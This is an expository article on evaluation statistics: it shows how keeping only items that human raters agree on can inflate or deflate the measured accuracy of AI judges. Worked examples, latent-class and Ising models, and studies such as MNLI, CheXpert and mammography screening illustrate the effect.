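Suppose that among items of equal difficulty, the raters' agreement tells us nothing about whether the proxy is right. An item of difficulty x then survives the filter and gets a correct answer from the proxy with probability g(x) × a(x). Hence

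true accuracy on the agreed subset = E[g × a] / E[g]

The covariance of g and a, Cov(g, a), is E[g × a] − E[g] × E[a]. Subtracting E[a] from both sides of the equation therefore gives

true accuracy on the agreed subset − true accuracy on all items = Cov(g, a) / E[g]

The covariance is positive if the proxy tends to be more accurate on items where people agree more often. It is zero if the proxy's accuracy is unrelated to human agreement, and negative if the proxy does best where people disagree.

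Developers don't observe the proxy's true accuracy on the agreed subset. They count matches with the agreed labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose there are two raters and two possible labels, and each rater is right with probability r(x). Both raters are wrong with probability (1 − r)², and the proxy then loses a point if it is right and gains one if it is wrong. These label errors lower the score by E[(1 − r)² × (2a − 1)] / E[g], so altogether

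inflation = (Cov(g, a) − E[(1 − r)² × (2a − 1)]) / E[g]

The deduction is positive as long as the proxy usually does better than chance on the items that mislead both raters. Whether the filter overstates accuracy depends on which of the two terms is larger.

### An example with easy and hard items

Suppose 70% of items are easy and 30% are hard. The proxy and each human rater are each right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. Within each group of items, their errors are independent, and positive and negative items are equally common. The proxy's true accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%.

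| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 90.5% | 52% | 78.95% |
| Two raters agree and the proxy matches them | 85.75% | 28% | 68.425% |

The proxy's score on the agreed subset is 68.425 / 78.95, or 86.7%, which is 2.2 points too high. With only two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares and the two differences between them:

Cov(g, a) = 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.905 − 0.52) × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.0283

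Dividing by 0.7895 gives 3.6 points, so the proxy's true accuracy on the agreed items is 88.1%. Wrong labels, which make up 6.3% of the agreed labels, offset 1.4 points of that gain.

The filter separates easy items from hard ones only roughly. Hard items still make up a fifth of the agreed subset, because two people who are nearly guessing often give the same answer. Nearly a third of the contested items are easy ones on which someone made a mistake. The proxy is right on 88.1% of the agreed items and 71.1% of the contested ones. Multiplying this 17-point gap by the 21% of items discarded gives the same 3.6-point inflation as the covariance.

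The inflation grows if developers require more raters to agree.

| Reference label | Items kept | Labels that are correct | Proxy's true accuracy on kept items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 88.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% |
| Two who agree | 79% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Three who agree | 68% | 97.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Five who agree | 57% | 99.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

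In the previous section's example, where all items were equally difficult, requiring stricter agreement brought the score closer to the proxy's true accuracy but never above it. Here, where difficulty varies, the score exceeds the true accuracy as soon as two raters must agree. When five raters must agree, the labels are almost perfect, but the score is 8.8 points too high because hardly any hard items remain. Requiring still more raters would push the score towards 95%, the proxy's accuracy on easy items.

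### A proxy with different weaknesses

A second proxy could also be right 84.5% of the time, while the 30% of items that are hard for it are unrelated to the ones that are hard for people. Its accuracy would then be 84.5% on both the items people find easy and the ones they find hard, so the covariance would be zero and the filter wouldn't change its true accuracy. The only remaining effect would come from label errors, which would lower its score.

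| Raters who must agree | Score if the proxy's hard items are unrelated to the people's | Score if they are the same | Overlap at which the score is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80.2% | 86.7% | 77% |
| Three | 82.6% | 90.1% | 48% |
| Five | 84.1% | 93.3% | 33% |

The last column gives the share of the items hard for people that must also be hard for the proxy before its score reaches the true 84.5%. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 30%. With two raters, the overlap must be large before the filter overstates accuracy, because label errors hide much of the effect. With five, almost any overlap beyond chance is enough.

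The two proxies are equally accurate, but the one that tends to err on the items people find hard scores 6.5 points higher with two raters and 9 points higher with five. Comparing two systems on the items raters agreed on is therefore safe only if both systems share the raters' difficulties to a similar degree. In the study by Gilardi and colleagues, the crowd workers probably had more in common with the student raters than ChatGPT did. That would have favoured the crowd workers, so ChatGPT's lead is still convincing.

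The filter can also understate a proxy's accuracy. A proxy that was right on 95% of both hard and easy items would score only 89.3% on the items where two people agree. It would lose points when both people were wrong, and the filter would remove many of the items where it did better than they did.

The opposite error arises when hard items are misleading. Suppose the raters and the proxy are each right on only 40% of the hard items, perhaps because a wrong answer sounds more polished. Two raters still agree with each other as often as before, and so do the proxy and the raters, so the proxy's reported score is still 86.7%. But its true accuracy falls to 78.5%, so the score is inflated by 8.2 points. Label errors now raise the score, since the proxy usually makes the same mistake as the raters. Adding raters would not reveal the problem, because 60% and 40% accuracy on the hard items produce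 exactly the same patterns of votes when positive and negative items are equally common.

### The latent-class model overstates accuracy too

The previous section's latent-class model keeps the contested items, but it assumes that all items with the same true label are equally difficult. When fitted to two people and the proxy in the original example, it overestimates the accuracy of all three.

Each pair matches on m = 78.95% of the items, so 2m − 1 is 0.579. The formula for three raters gives

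2p − 1 = √(0.579 × 0.579 / 0.579) = √0.579 = 0.761

which puts the proxy's accuracy, p, at 88.0% instead of 84.5%. The fit gives no warning of this. The model predicts that all three say "yes" to 34.2% of items and "no" to another 34.2%, and that each of the six split patterns accounts for 5.3%. These are exactly the shares in the example.

The error comes from squaring after averaging instead of before. When raters have the same accuracy a(x) on each item, 2m − 1 equals the average of (2a − 1)², which in the example is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2², or 0.579. The model's formula uses the square of the average of 2a − 1 instead, which is only 0.69², or 0.476. The difference, 0.103, is the variance of 2a − 1 across items, which comes from differences in difficulty but is attributed to skill under the model.

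For the second proxy, whose hard items are unrelated to the ones people find hard, the same formula gives 81.3%, which is too low. Like the filter, the model gives a higher accuracy estimate to a proxy whose hard items are also hard for people. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the general formulas for three tests and conclude that these formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

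Errors of this kind can be much larger in real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses three hearing tests that 666 people took, along with a reference test that showed who was really impaired.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by the reference | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| False positives, by the model | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
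| Missed cases, by the reference | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |
| Missed cases, by the model | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |

A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates produced an even wider gap. It asked in three different ways whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and the university's records showed the true answers. The model estimated that 2.1% of those with a D or an F denied it when asked directly, but the records showed that 26.2% did. People who have forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not mention it, will probably deny it however the question is worded, and the model treats their consistent answers as correct.

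Spencer traces the general pattern to a result that John Uebersax published in 1988. A latent-class model divides items into the two classes that best explain the votes, and these classes may not match the truth. Suppose the votes depend on the truth only through the model's classes. Some truly negative items will fall into the model's positive class, where raters say "yes" more often. The actual false-positive rate averages over the truly negative items in both classes, so it is at least as high as the model's estimate, which covers only the model's negative class. The same reasoning applies to missed cases.

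That condition can fail when difficulty varies, and the resulting bias can go in either direction. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard simulated 4,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease, taking six tests that shared some difficulty. Each test had a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. The independence model overestimated specificity at 97.3% and underestimated sensitivity at 86.8%.

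Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compares ways of reading one position in a gene and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. The assumption is less reasonable for a judge that marks open-ended answers, because the answers range from obvious to borderline.

### Models that include difficulty or dependence

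Statisticians have several ways to relax the assumption. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009, gives every rater j an ability αⱼ and every item i an ease βᵢ. The rater labels the item correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ))

Every rater performs at about chance on items with an ease close to zero, and even a mediocre rater is reliable on items with a high ease. For raters with an ability of 1, the easy items in the example have an ease of 2.94 and the hard ones 0.41. Raters' errors are independent once the true label and the ease are fixed.

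GLAD requires each item's ease to be positive, so a rater with positive ability never does worse than chance on any item. This rules out misleading items, such as one that every rater gets right only 40% of the time. If an item misleads most raters into the same wrong answer, GLAD will tend to treat that answer as the truth.

Random-effects models describe difficulty as a continuous quantity that varies from case to case. In the version that Qu, Tan and Kutner published in 1996, test j is positive with probability

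P(positive) = Φ(βⱼ + σb)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, βⱼ depends on the test and the true status, and b is a random amount that differs from case to case but is the same for every test. A large σ means that the tests tend to succeed and fail together. Erosheva and Joutard's simulation used β = 2.31 and σ = 1.5 for people with the disease. A test then detects 99% of average cases, 79% of cases one standard deviation harder and only 25% of cases two standard deviations harder, for an overall sensitivity of 90%.

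Finite-mixture models use groups instead of a continuous scale. Some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and the tests err independently on the rest. If half of the people with a disease are clear cases and a test detects 80% of the others, its sensitivity is again 90%. The example with easy and hard items has the same form, except that raters still make a few mistakes on the easy ones.

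### Why the data may not show which model is right

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that assuming the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is wrong.

In the example, if the two people and the proxy are equally accurate on each item, any pattern of difficulty in which (2a − 1)² averages 0.579 fits their votes perfectly. Here are four such patterns, with the share of items on which adding a fourth rater of the same kind would produce a 2–2 split.

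| Pattern of difficulty | Proxy's true accuracy | All three raters match | Four raters split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally difficult | 88.0% | 68.4% | 6.6% |
| 70% easy (95% right), 30% hard (60% right) | 84.5% | 68.4% | 11.3% |
| 58% certain, 42% coin flips | 79.0% | 68.4% | 15.8% |
| 70% easy (95% right), 30% misleading (40% right) | 78.5% | 68.4% | 11.3% |

The third pattern resembles Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's account of annotation, in which raters agree on easy items and guess on hard ones. This pattern gives the lowest accuracy that these votes allow if nobody does worse than chance on any item, and the independence model gives the highest. With three raters, the possible accuracies therefore span nine points even under favourable assumptions.

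Adding a fourth rater would help, because the patterns would produce different numbers of 2–2 splits. But the extra ratings could not distinguish hard items from misleading ones, and real raters also differ in ability, which makes the patterns harder to tell apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating schistosomiasis tests, reports that the random-effects and finite-mixture forms are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, even though they give substantially different estimates.

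Erosheva and Joutard use six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women to illustrate the problem. In the misfit rows below, lower numbers mean a model reproduces the test results more closely.

| | Independent errors | Random effects | Finite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit, Pearson measure | 605 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Misfit, likelihood-ratio measure | 180 | 42 | 76 |
| Sensitivity of the Syva-DFA test | 83.5% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
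| Sensitivity of the GenProbe test | 86.3% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Sensitivity of the culture test | 98.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |

The data are clear evidence against independent errors. The random-effects and finite-mixture models have the same number of parameters and fit equally well by the Pearson measure, yet their sensitivity estimates for the Syva-DFA and GenProbe tests differ by more than 11 points. Compared with the independence model, the random-effects model lowers every sensitivity estimate in the table, while the finite mixture raises two of them. The random-effects model fits better by the likelihood-ratio measure, but fit is an uncertain guide because, in the simulations, the best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data. Specificity estimates hardly depended on the choice of model and stayed above 99% throughout.

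Albert and Dodd recommend reporting a range of estimates from several models. Knowing how the tests work can narrow the choice of model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for dependence: tests may measure the same substance, or they may all be less sensitive to mild disease. Developers could similarly check whether two judges share a base model or grade many borderline answers.

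True labels for some cases help more than a better model does. In a follow-up, Albert and Dodd found that true labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health. Human raters can supply these labels only if they judge the hard items reliably, and a simple agreement filter would leave those items out.

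### Dependence among AI judges

Panels of AI judges raise the same problem, since their models often learn from overlapping data. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the dependence directly instead of attributing it to difficulty. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j says "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes on items with a given true label is proportional to

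exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here hⱼ describes how readily judge j says "yes", and Wⱼₖ describes how the votes of judges j and k are related. A positive Wⱼₖ makes a joint "yes" more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Setting every Wⱼₖ to zero recovers the independence model.

If these links are the same for positive and negative items, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, though with different weights. If the links differ, the best rule must also account for pairs of votes. For example, judges might vote independently on harmless messages but respond to the same alarming phrase in harmful ones, so a lopsided vote is itself informative. The paper proves that in some of these cases, a method that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges are added, even if each judge does better than chance, while a method that uses the links approaches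 perfect accuracy.

In a constructed example with three judges, the independence model has the correct error rates for every judge but still misclassifies an item. Judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote alike, and positive and negative items are equally common. Judge 1 says "no" to the item and the others say "yes". The independence model gives the item a 96.8% chance of being positive, but the correct figure is 3.8%, because this combination of votes, though rare for any item, is 25 times rarer for positive items than for negative ones. The example is extreme, since nobody would knowingly choose judges like 1 and 3, who say "yes" to more than 90% of negative items and to fewer than 30% of positive ones.

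The improvement on ordinary tasks was smaller but consistent. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined the votes without using the reference labels, then checked the results against those labels.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links |
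|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Unusually, the toxicity figures cover many contested items. For half of the comments in that set, between a quarter and three quarters of the human annotators saw toxicity. However, the reference label was the human majority, so the gain there shows closer agreement with most annotators, which may not be the same as being right about such comments.

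These models need more data than a typical validation provides. With six judges, the version with separate links has 43 unknowns, and the 64 possible combinations of votes supply 63 independent figures. With two people and a proxy, even the simpler version has ten unknowns, but the votes supply only seven figures. The Ising model is therefore more useful for combining a panel's verdicts than for checking one proxy against two raters. The paper also relates it to the difficulty models by showing that when a hidden factor weakly influences all the judges, their votes approximately follow an Ising model.

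### Bounds that do not assume independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies how to infer the prevalence of a property, such as toxicity, from the judges' votes when their errors can depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, the votes place no limits on the prevalence. The judges might vote the same way on toxic and harmless messages, in which case any prevalence from 0% to 100% would produce the same data. Assuming that toxic messages get at least as many "yes" votes as harmless ones does not help, because equal numbers would satisfy that assumption too.

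Labelled examples from outside the main data set can narrow the range. Suppose they show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and that the judge says "yes" to a share w of all items. Then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ w / a

The upper limit holds because the judge labels at least a fraction a of the positive items "yes", so there can be at most w / a of them. The same argument applied to the negative items gives the lower limit.

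Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or non-toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of them toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. These figures put the prevalence of toxic responses between 49.7% and 70.7%, and allowing for sampling error in the sensitivity and specificity widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. The true prevalence was 65.0%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, two less accurate judges, did not narrow the range.

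The limits are wide because they treat the two rates as minimums. If the rates were exact, the usual correction would give 65.0%, but a judge's rates may change from one set of items to another. Minimums are safer, provided the true rates don't fall below them. If developers measured GPT-4's sensitivity only on agreed items and got an inflated 90%, the upper limit would be 56.2 / 90, or 62.4%, which is below the true prevalence.

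The same data show how strongly the errors of AI judges can cluster. If the three judges' errors were independent, their separate error rates imply that all three would have missed 4.5% of the toxic responses, but all three missed 14.2%. They would all have wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless responses, but they all flagged 4.3%. Either shared difficulty or a shared misunderstanding of what counts as toxic would produce this clustering, and the rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

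### What a panel's consensus measures

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the reliability of a panel's verdict on each item. Their judges choose between two answers, A and B, and the model explains the log-odds that judge j gives to answer A on item i:

log-odds = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + effects of the judging conditions + random error

where qᵢ is how strongly the panel as a whole prefers A, aⱼ is how closely judge j follows that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The conditions include the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. The paper states that qᵢ is the panel's consensus preference "rather than a correctness oracle". If every judge prefers the more polished of two answers and that answer is wrong, qᵢ will be large and point in the wrong direction. Other latent-class models are open to the same reading, even when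 they call their hidden variable the true label.

Ba and colleagues turn the model into a risk score that needs no reference labels. An item gets a high score if the panel's preference is weak, if individual judges differ from what the others' answers predict, or if the verdict is sensitive to the judging conditions. This sensitivity can expose some mistakes that a vote count would miss. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges preferred answer A, but the human vote went to B. The risk score was still 0.967 out of 1 because the judges' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

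Across five benchmarks, a randomly chosen wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best simpler measure. The score also did better than the simpler measures on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's verdicts differed from the human vote 34.3% of the time overall, and 19.5% of the time in the half with the lowest risk scores. Some of these differences must be matters of taste, but 19.5% is still high for the half that the method ranks as safest.

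Accuracy rises in the low-risk half, as it does in an agreed subset, because the selection favours items on which the panel does well. But this selection need not mislead anyone, because a developer can calculate the same score for new items, accept the low-risk verdicts and send the rest to people. The accuracy of the low-risk half then applies to the verdicts the developer accepts, provided the new items resemble the old ones. A developer can't filter new items by human agreement in this way, because nobody knows whether people would agree on an item until they have labelled it.

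## Measured accuracy at different levels of human agreement

Researchers can measure how much worse a real AI judge does on items that divide people by keeping every item, grouping the items by how many raters agreed, and scoring the judge on each group. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for several language models. The models usually scored highest on the items where people agreed, but those were also the items on which they fell furthest short of human raters.

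### Scores on unanimous and divided items

The two largest datasets in the paper, SNLI and MNLI, test natural language inference. Each item consists of two sentences, and the rater decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One item pairs a description of three women in suits walking past a building with the statement that three women are travelling on foot. All five human raters decided that the statement follows, but the model Llama 3.1 8B labelled it "neither".

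Each dataset has about 10,000 items with five human labels each, and the majority label is the reference. The judge in the table below, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered every item 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its label. The figures show how often that label matched the human majority, with each group's share of the items in brackets. MNLI has two parts, called matched and mismatched.

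| Dataset | All items | All five raters agree | Four of five agree | Three or fewer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 82% | 89% (58%) | 78% (25%) | 61% (16%) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 83% | 90% (60%) | 77% (24%) | 62% (14%) |
| SNLI | 76% | 80% (55%) | 76% (28%) | 61% (15%) |

The weighted average of the group accuracies matches the overall accuracy in each row. For the first row, (0.58 × 89 + 0.25 × 78 + 0.16 × 61) / 0.99 is 81.7%. Dividing by 0.99 corrects for the published shares, which add up to 99% because of rounding. The same calculation gives 82.8% for the second row and 75.9% for the third.

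A developer who kept only the unanimous items would report 89% accuracy instead of 82% on MNLI (matched), and 80% instead of 76% on SNLI. The rise is smaller on SNLI, even though the filter discards slightly more of it, because the judge scored about 71% on the contested items of both datasets but nine points lower on SNLI's unanimous items than on MNLI's.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar rise on QAGS, a set of 953 items in which three people judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Llama 3 70B matched the majority on 94% of the unanimous items and 74% of the others, or 87% overall. Dropping the items on which people disagreed, a third of the set, would raise measured accuracy by seven points.

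Some results show lower accuracy where people agree more. In DICES, 100 to 150 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. Llama 3 70B matched the majority on 34% of the conversations where at least 80% of people agreed, compared with 43% where fewer than 60% did. Keeping only the conversations with at least 80% agreement would lower its score from 39% to 34%. With three possible answers, a score this low suggests that the model applied a different standard from most people, and such a difference can be largest in clear cases.

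When GPT-4 compared answers by Claude and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, it matched 57% of unanimous votes and 76% of votes with a narrower majority. Only 14 votes were unanimous, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of measure can also change whether accuracy rises or falls with human agreement. Three experts rated the coherence of 1,600 summaries in SummEval on a five-point scale. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and ordered scores. Mistral Large 2's alpha with the experts' median score was 0.35 on the unanimous summaries and 0.55 on the most contested ones. The alpha was probably lower on the unanimous summaries because the experts agreed most often on extreme scores, while Mistral gave no summary a 1 and hardly any a 5. Its rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the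 scores, was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62 against 0.57).

### Why a judge can look as good as a person

The main argument of *Beyond Correlation* is about the many validations that compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and accept the judge if the two figures are close. The next table shows this comparison using Krippendorff's alpha.

| | All items | All five agree | Four of five agree | Three or fewer agree |
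|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, people with each other | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| MNLI, judge with the majority | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| SNLI, people with each other | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| SNLI, judge with the majority | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The judge seems slightly more reliable than a person across all the MNLI items. It seems far more reliable on the contested items but clearly less reliable on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall result is an illusion produced by the contested items. They argue that if the judge really approximated the human majority, it would not do worse than a person on the items where the majority is clearest.

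This reversal is partly due to how alpha is calculated. People have an alpha of 1.00 on unanimous items by definition. When five people split three to two, only four of the ten possible pairs match, so their alpha has to be low. The judge also has an advantage because it is compared with the majority. The paper allows a more even comparison by reporting the share of individual labels that match the majority. On MNLI, people score 100%, 80% and about 60% in the three groups, while the judge scores 89%, 78% and 61%. By this measure, the judge is roughly level with a person on contested items and 11 points behind on unanimous ones. Overall, the judge scores 82% and people score 88%, although people have a small advantage because each person's own vote helps to form the majority.

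A labeller that answers at random can look as good as a person if people disagree enough. With two possible labels, random answers match any given rater half the time, so a random labeller does as well as a person when people disagree on half the items. The team demonstrated this with simulated raters. In the yes-or-no data that their published code generates, two raters disagree on 200 of 300 items, so they agree only 33% of the time, while a random labeller would agree with either of them about 50% of the time.

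Real raters seldom disagree that often on yes-or-no questions, but a judge that is only somewhat worse than a person benefits even when they disagree much less. In the validation of the judge for the *Eudaimonia* benchmark, for example, two of six annotators labelled each of 90 chatbot replies as a violation or not. The annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, and the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, so the paper describes the judge as about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

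The judge's accuracy on the agreed replies can be calculated from these percentages. The two annotators agreed on 80 of the 90 replies, and the half-point rule gives the judge ten matches out of 20 on the other ten. The judge had 156 matches out of 180 in total, so it had 146 out of 160 on the agreed replies. By the annotators' shared standard, it was therefore wrong on seven of those 80 replies, an error rate of almost 9%, while the gap in the published comparison is two percentage points.

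*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) contains a more extreme case. The paper studies what chatbots do when a user disputes their claims, using Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to classify each reply by whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The judge's kappa with one expert was 0.52, and that expert's kappa with a second expert was 0.54. The paper suggests from this that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. But on replies that both experts classified the same way, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Its agreement rose to 85.2% when the four categories were merged into two, keeping or dropping the claim, so most of its disagreements were over finer distinctions on which the experts had agreed.

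An agreement filter would probably have lowered the score here too. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the judge must have matched the first expert on at least 52% of the full sample. However, the second expert labelled only 100 of the 320 replies, and that smaller sample may have had a different mix of replies.

A developer who drops the items people disagree on and reports that an AI judge is "89% accurate" will usually overstate how often it matches people in ordinary use. If the developer keeps those items and claims the judge is "as reliable as a person", they may be overlooking its mistakes on the items where people agree. The safest evidence for this second claim is a comparison between the judge and people on the items where people agree, provided the way those items were selected doesn't guarantee a human score of 100%.

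### Tests that allow for low agreement

A formal test can guard against the random-labeller effect, but only if people agree to some extent. The test by Omar and colleagues repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates the panel's alpha. The model passes if alpha does not fall by more than a set margin. This margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha), so it is wider where people agree less. In simulations, a random labeller never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that level. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and at least five of their own 20 datasets fall below this threshold.

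Low human agreement can also hide differences between models. Omar and colleagues used a sample from ChaosNLI (Nie et al., 2020), an early dataset built around human disagreement about inference. Human alpha in that sample was 0.28, and replacing one person with any of 11 models produced values from 0.23 to 0.32. On SummEval, where human alpha was 0.60, the same models produced values from 0.28 to 0.65. Low agreement does not always narrow the range, though. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, human alpha was only 0.20, yet some models lowered it to about zero.

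The comparison with people is more reliable where agreement is high. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains both people's classifications of small photographs and the photographs' original labels, so accuracy does not depend on the people's votes. Human alpha was 0.88, and the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

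### A human score that is not 100% by construction

An earlier section proposed comparing a proxy with a person on agreed items that the person's own labels did not help to select. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, allows this comparison because five radiologists supplied the reference labels for 500 X-rays and three others labelled the same images separately. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these three with Gemini and GPT models on nine findings, such as an enlarged heart.

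When all five reference radiologists agreed, the other three matched them 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues explain this pattern by assuming that a new expert chooses the majority label as often as the existing experts did, which predicts 60% accuracy on a three-to-two split. Under that assumption, an expert would have practically no chance of scoring 80% on 100 such items.

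The paper reports F1 scores for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are right. On unanimous X-rays, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 22 points behind. On the most contested X-rays, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. An agreement filter would hardly have changed the models' scores for this finding, but it would have turned a small lead over the radiologists into a large deficit.

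On lung opacity, by contrast, the two models did best on the unanimous X-rays, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.90. But F1 depends on how common a finding is, and the groups contain different proportions of positive cases, so some of the differences in F1 between them have nothing to do with skill. Someone who is right on 90% of both positive and negative X-rays has an F1 of 0.90 if half the X-rays are positive, but only 0.15 if one in a hundred is. For pneumonia and consolidation, which were very rare among the unanimous X-rays, even the radiologists scored below 0.35.

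Similar overall figures can also hide differences between types of image. In *CheXthought* (2026), two people reading chest X-rays disagreed 31.8% of the time, and AI models disagreed with people 32.3% of the time. But for the label "no finding", people disagreed with each other in 26.4% of cases and with the models in 44.1%. The human and AI figures come from different sets of X-rays, so the comparison is rough.

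A specialised model can also score within the human range where people agree. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested one that grades prostate cancer from tissue samples. In a collection where three pathologists often disagreed, their weighted kappas were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67, and the model's was 0.62. In a second collection, the pathologists scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and the model scored 0.90. That put it at the bottom of the human range, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet fell well behind people on MNLI. The study compared two collections with different average agreement and did not sort individual samples by agreement, so contested samples may still account for some of the result.

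### A larger gap in judging conversations

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports a much steeper rise than the one on MNLI. Professional writers composed conversations, such as one between a shop assistant and someone choosing a phone, and language models generated alternatives to individual replies. Five people then rated each alternative, for example on how similar its content was to the writer's reply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

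On a five-point scale, an AI judge matched the most common human score in 34% of cases where two of the five people had chosen it, 38% where three or four had, and 63% where all five had. All five agreed on about a quarter of the data. If that share applies to these ratings, the judge's overall agreement was between 41% and 44%, and a developer who kept only unanimous items would overstate it by around 20 points. The gap in scores and the share of items discarded are both much larger here than on MNLI.

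For yes-or-no judgements, the corresponding figures were 75.5%, 80% and 93%. It is unclear how Subasic and colleagues formed these groups, because with five votes and two possible answers, the winning answer always gets at least three. Still, accuracy rises with agreement in both series, and they treat human disagreement as a valid measure of an item's difficulty.

### Easier items or cleaner labels

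The seven-point rise on MNLI could be an error, because unanimous items tend to be easier, or an improvement, because they also tend to have fewer wrong reference labels.

If every majority label on MNLI is right, the judge's true accuracy is 82%, and the 89% on unanimous items is inflated by seven points. But the published scores would also fit a judge that is 89% accurate at every level of agreement, in which case 82% is too low. That would happen if the unanimous labels were all right, the majority were wrong on 13% of the items with four matching votes and 34% of those with three, and the judge and the majority chose the same wrong answer half the time when both were wrong. The inflation could even exceed seven points if the judge often makes the same mistakes as the majority.

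The scores alone can't settle this, because the same human votes supply the reference labels and define the agreement groups. Settling it requires reference labels that don't depend on the raters, such as laboratory results, later diagnoses or answers that a program can check.

Breast-cancer screening shows that both causes can operate together. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examines a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus meeting settles their disagreements. For 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one of the two readers had flagged the mammogram. Keeping only the mammograms on which the readers agreed would therefore remove these cancers, presumably including many of the harder ones. Negative results were also less reliable when the readers had disagreed. Women whose mammograms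 the meeting dismissed after a disagreement had higher odds of a later cancer diagnosis than women whose mammograms both readers had called negative. The study did not involve AI, so it can't show whether a model would have missed the same cancers.

Agreement does not guarantee a correct label. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people judged whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, and the right answers were known in advance. Their kappa was 0.90, but their combined scores were correct 91.3% of the time. They recognised every true match but accepted 17.3% of the false ones. The annotators disagreed so rarely that they must have shared some of these errors, and an agreement filter would have kept the shared errors as reference labels.

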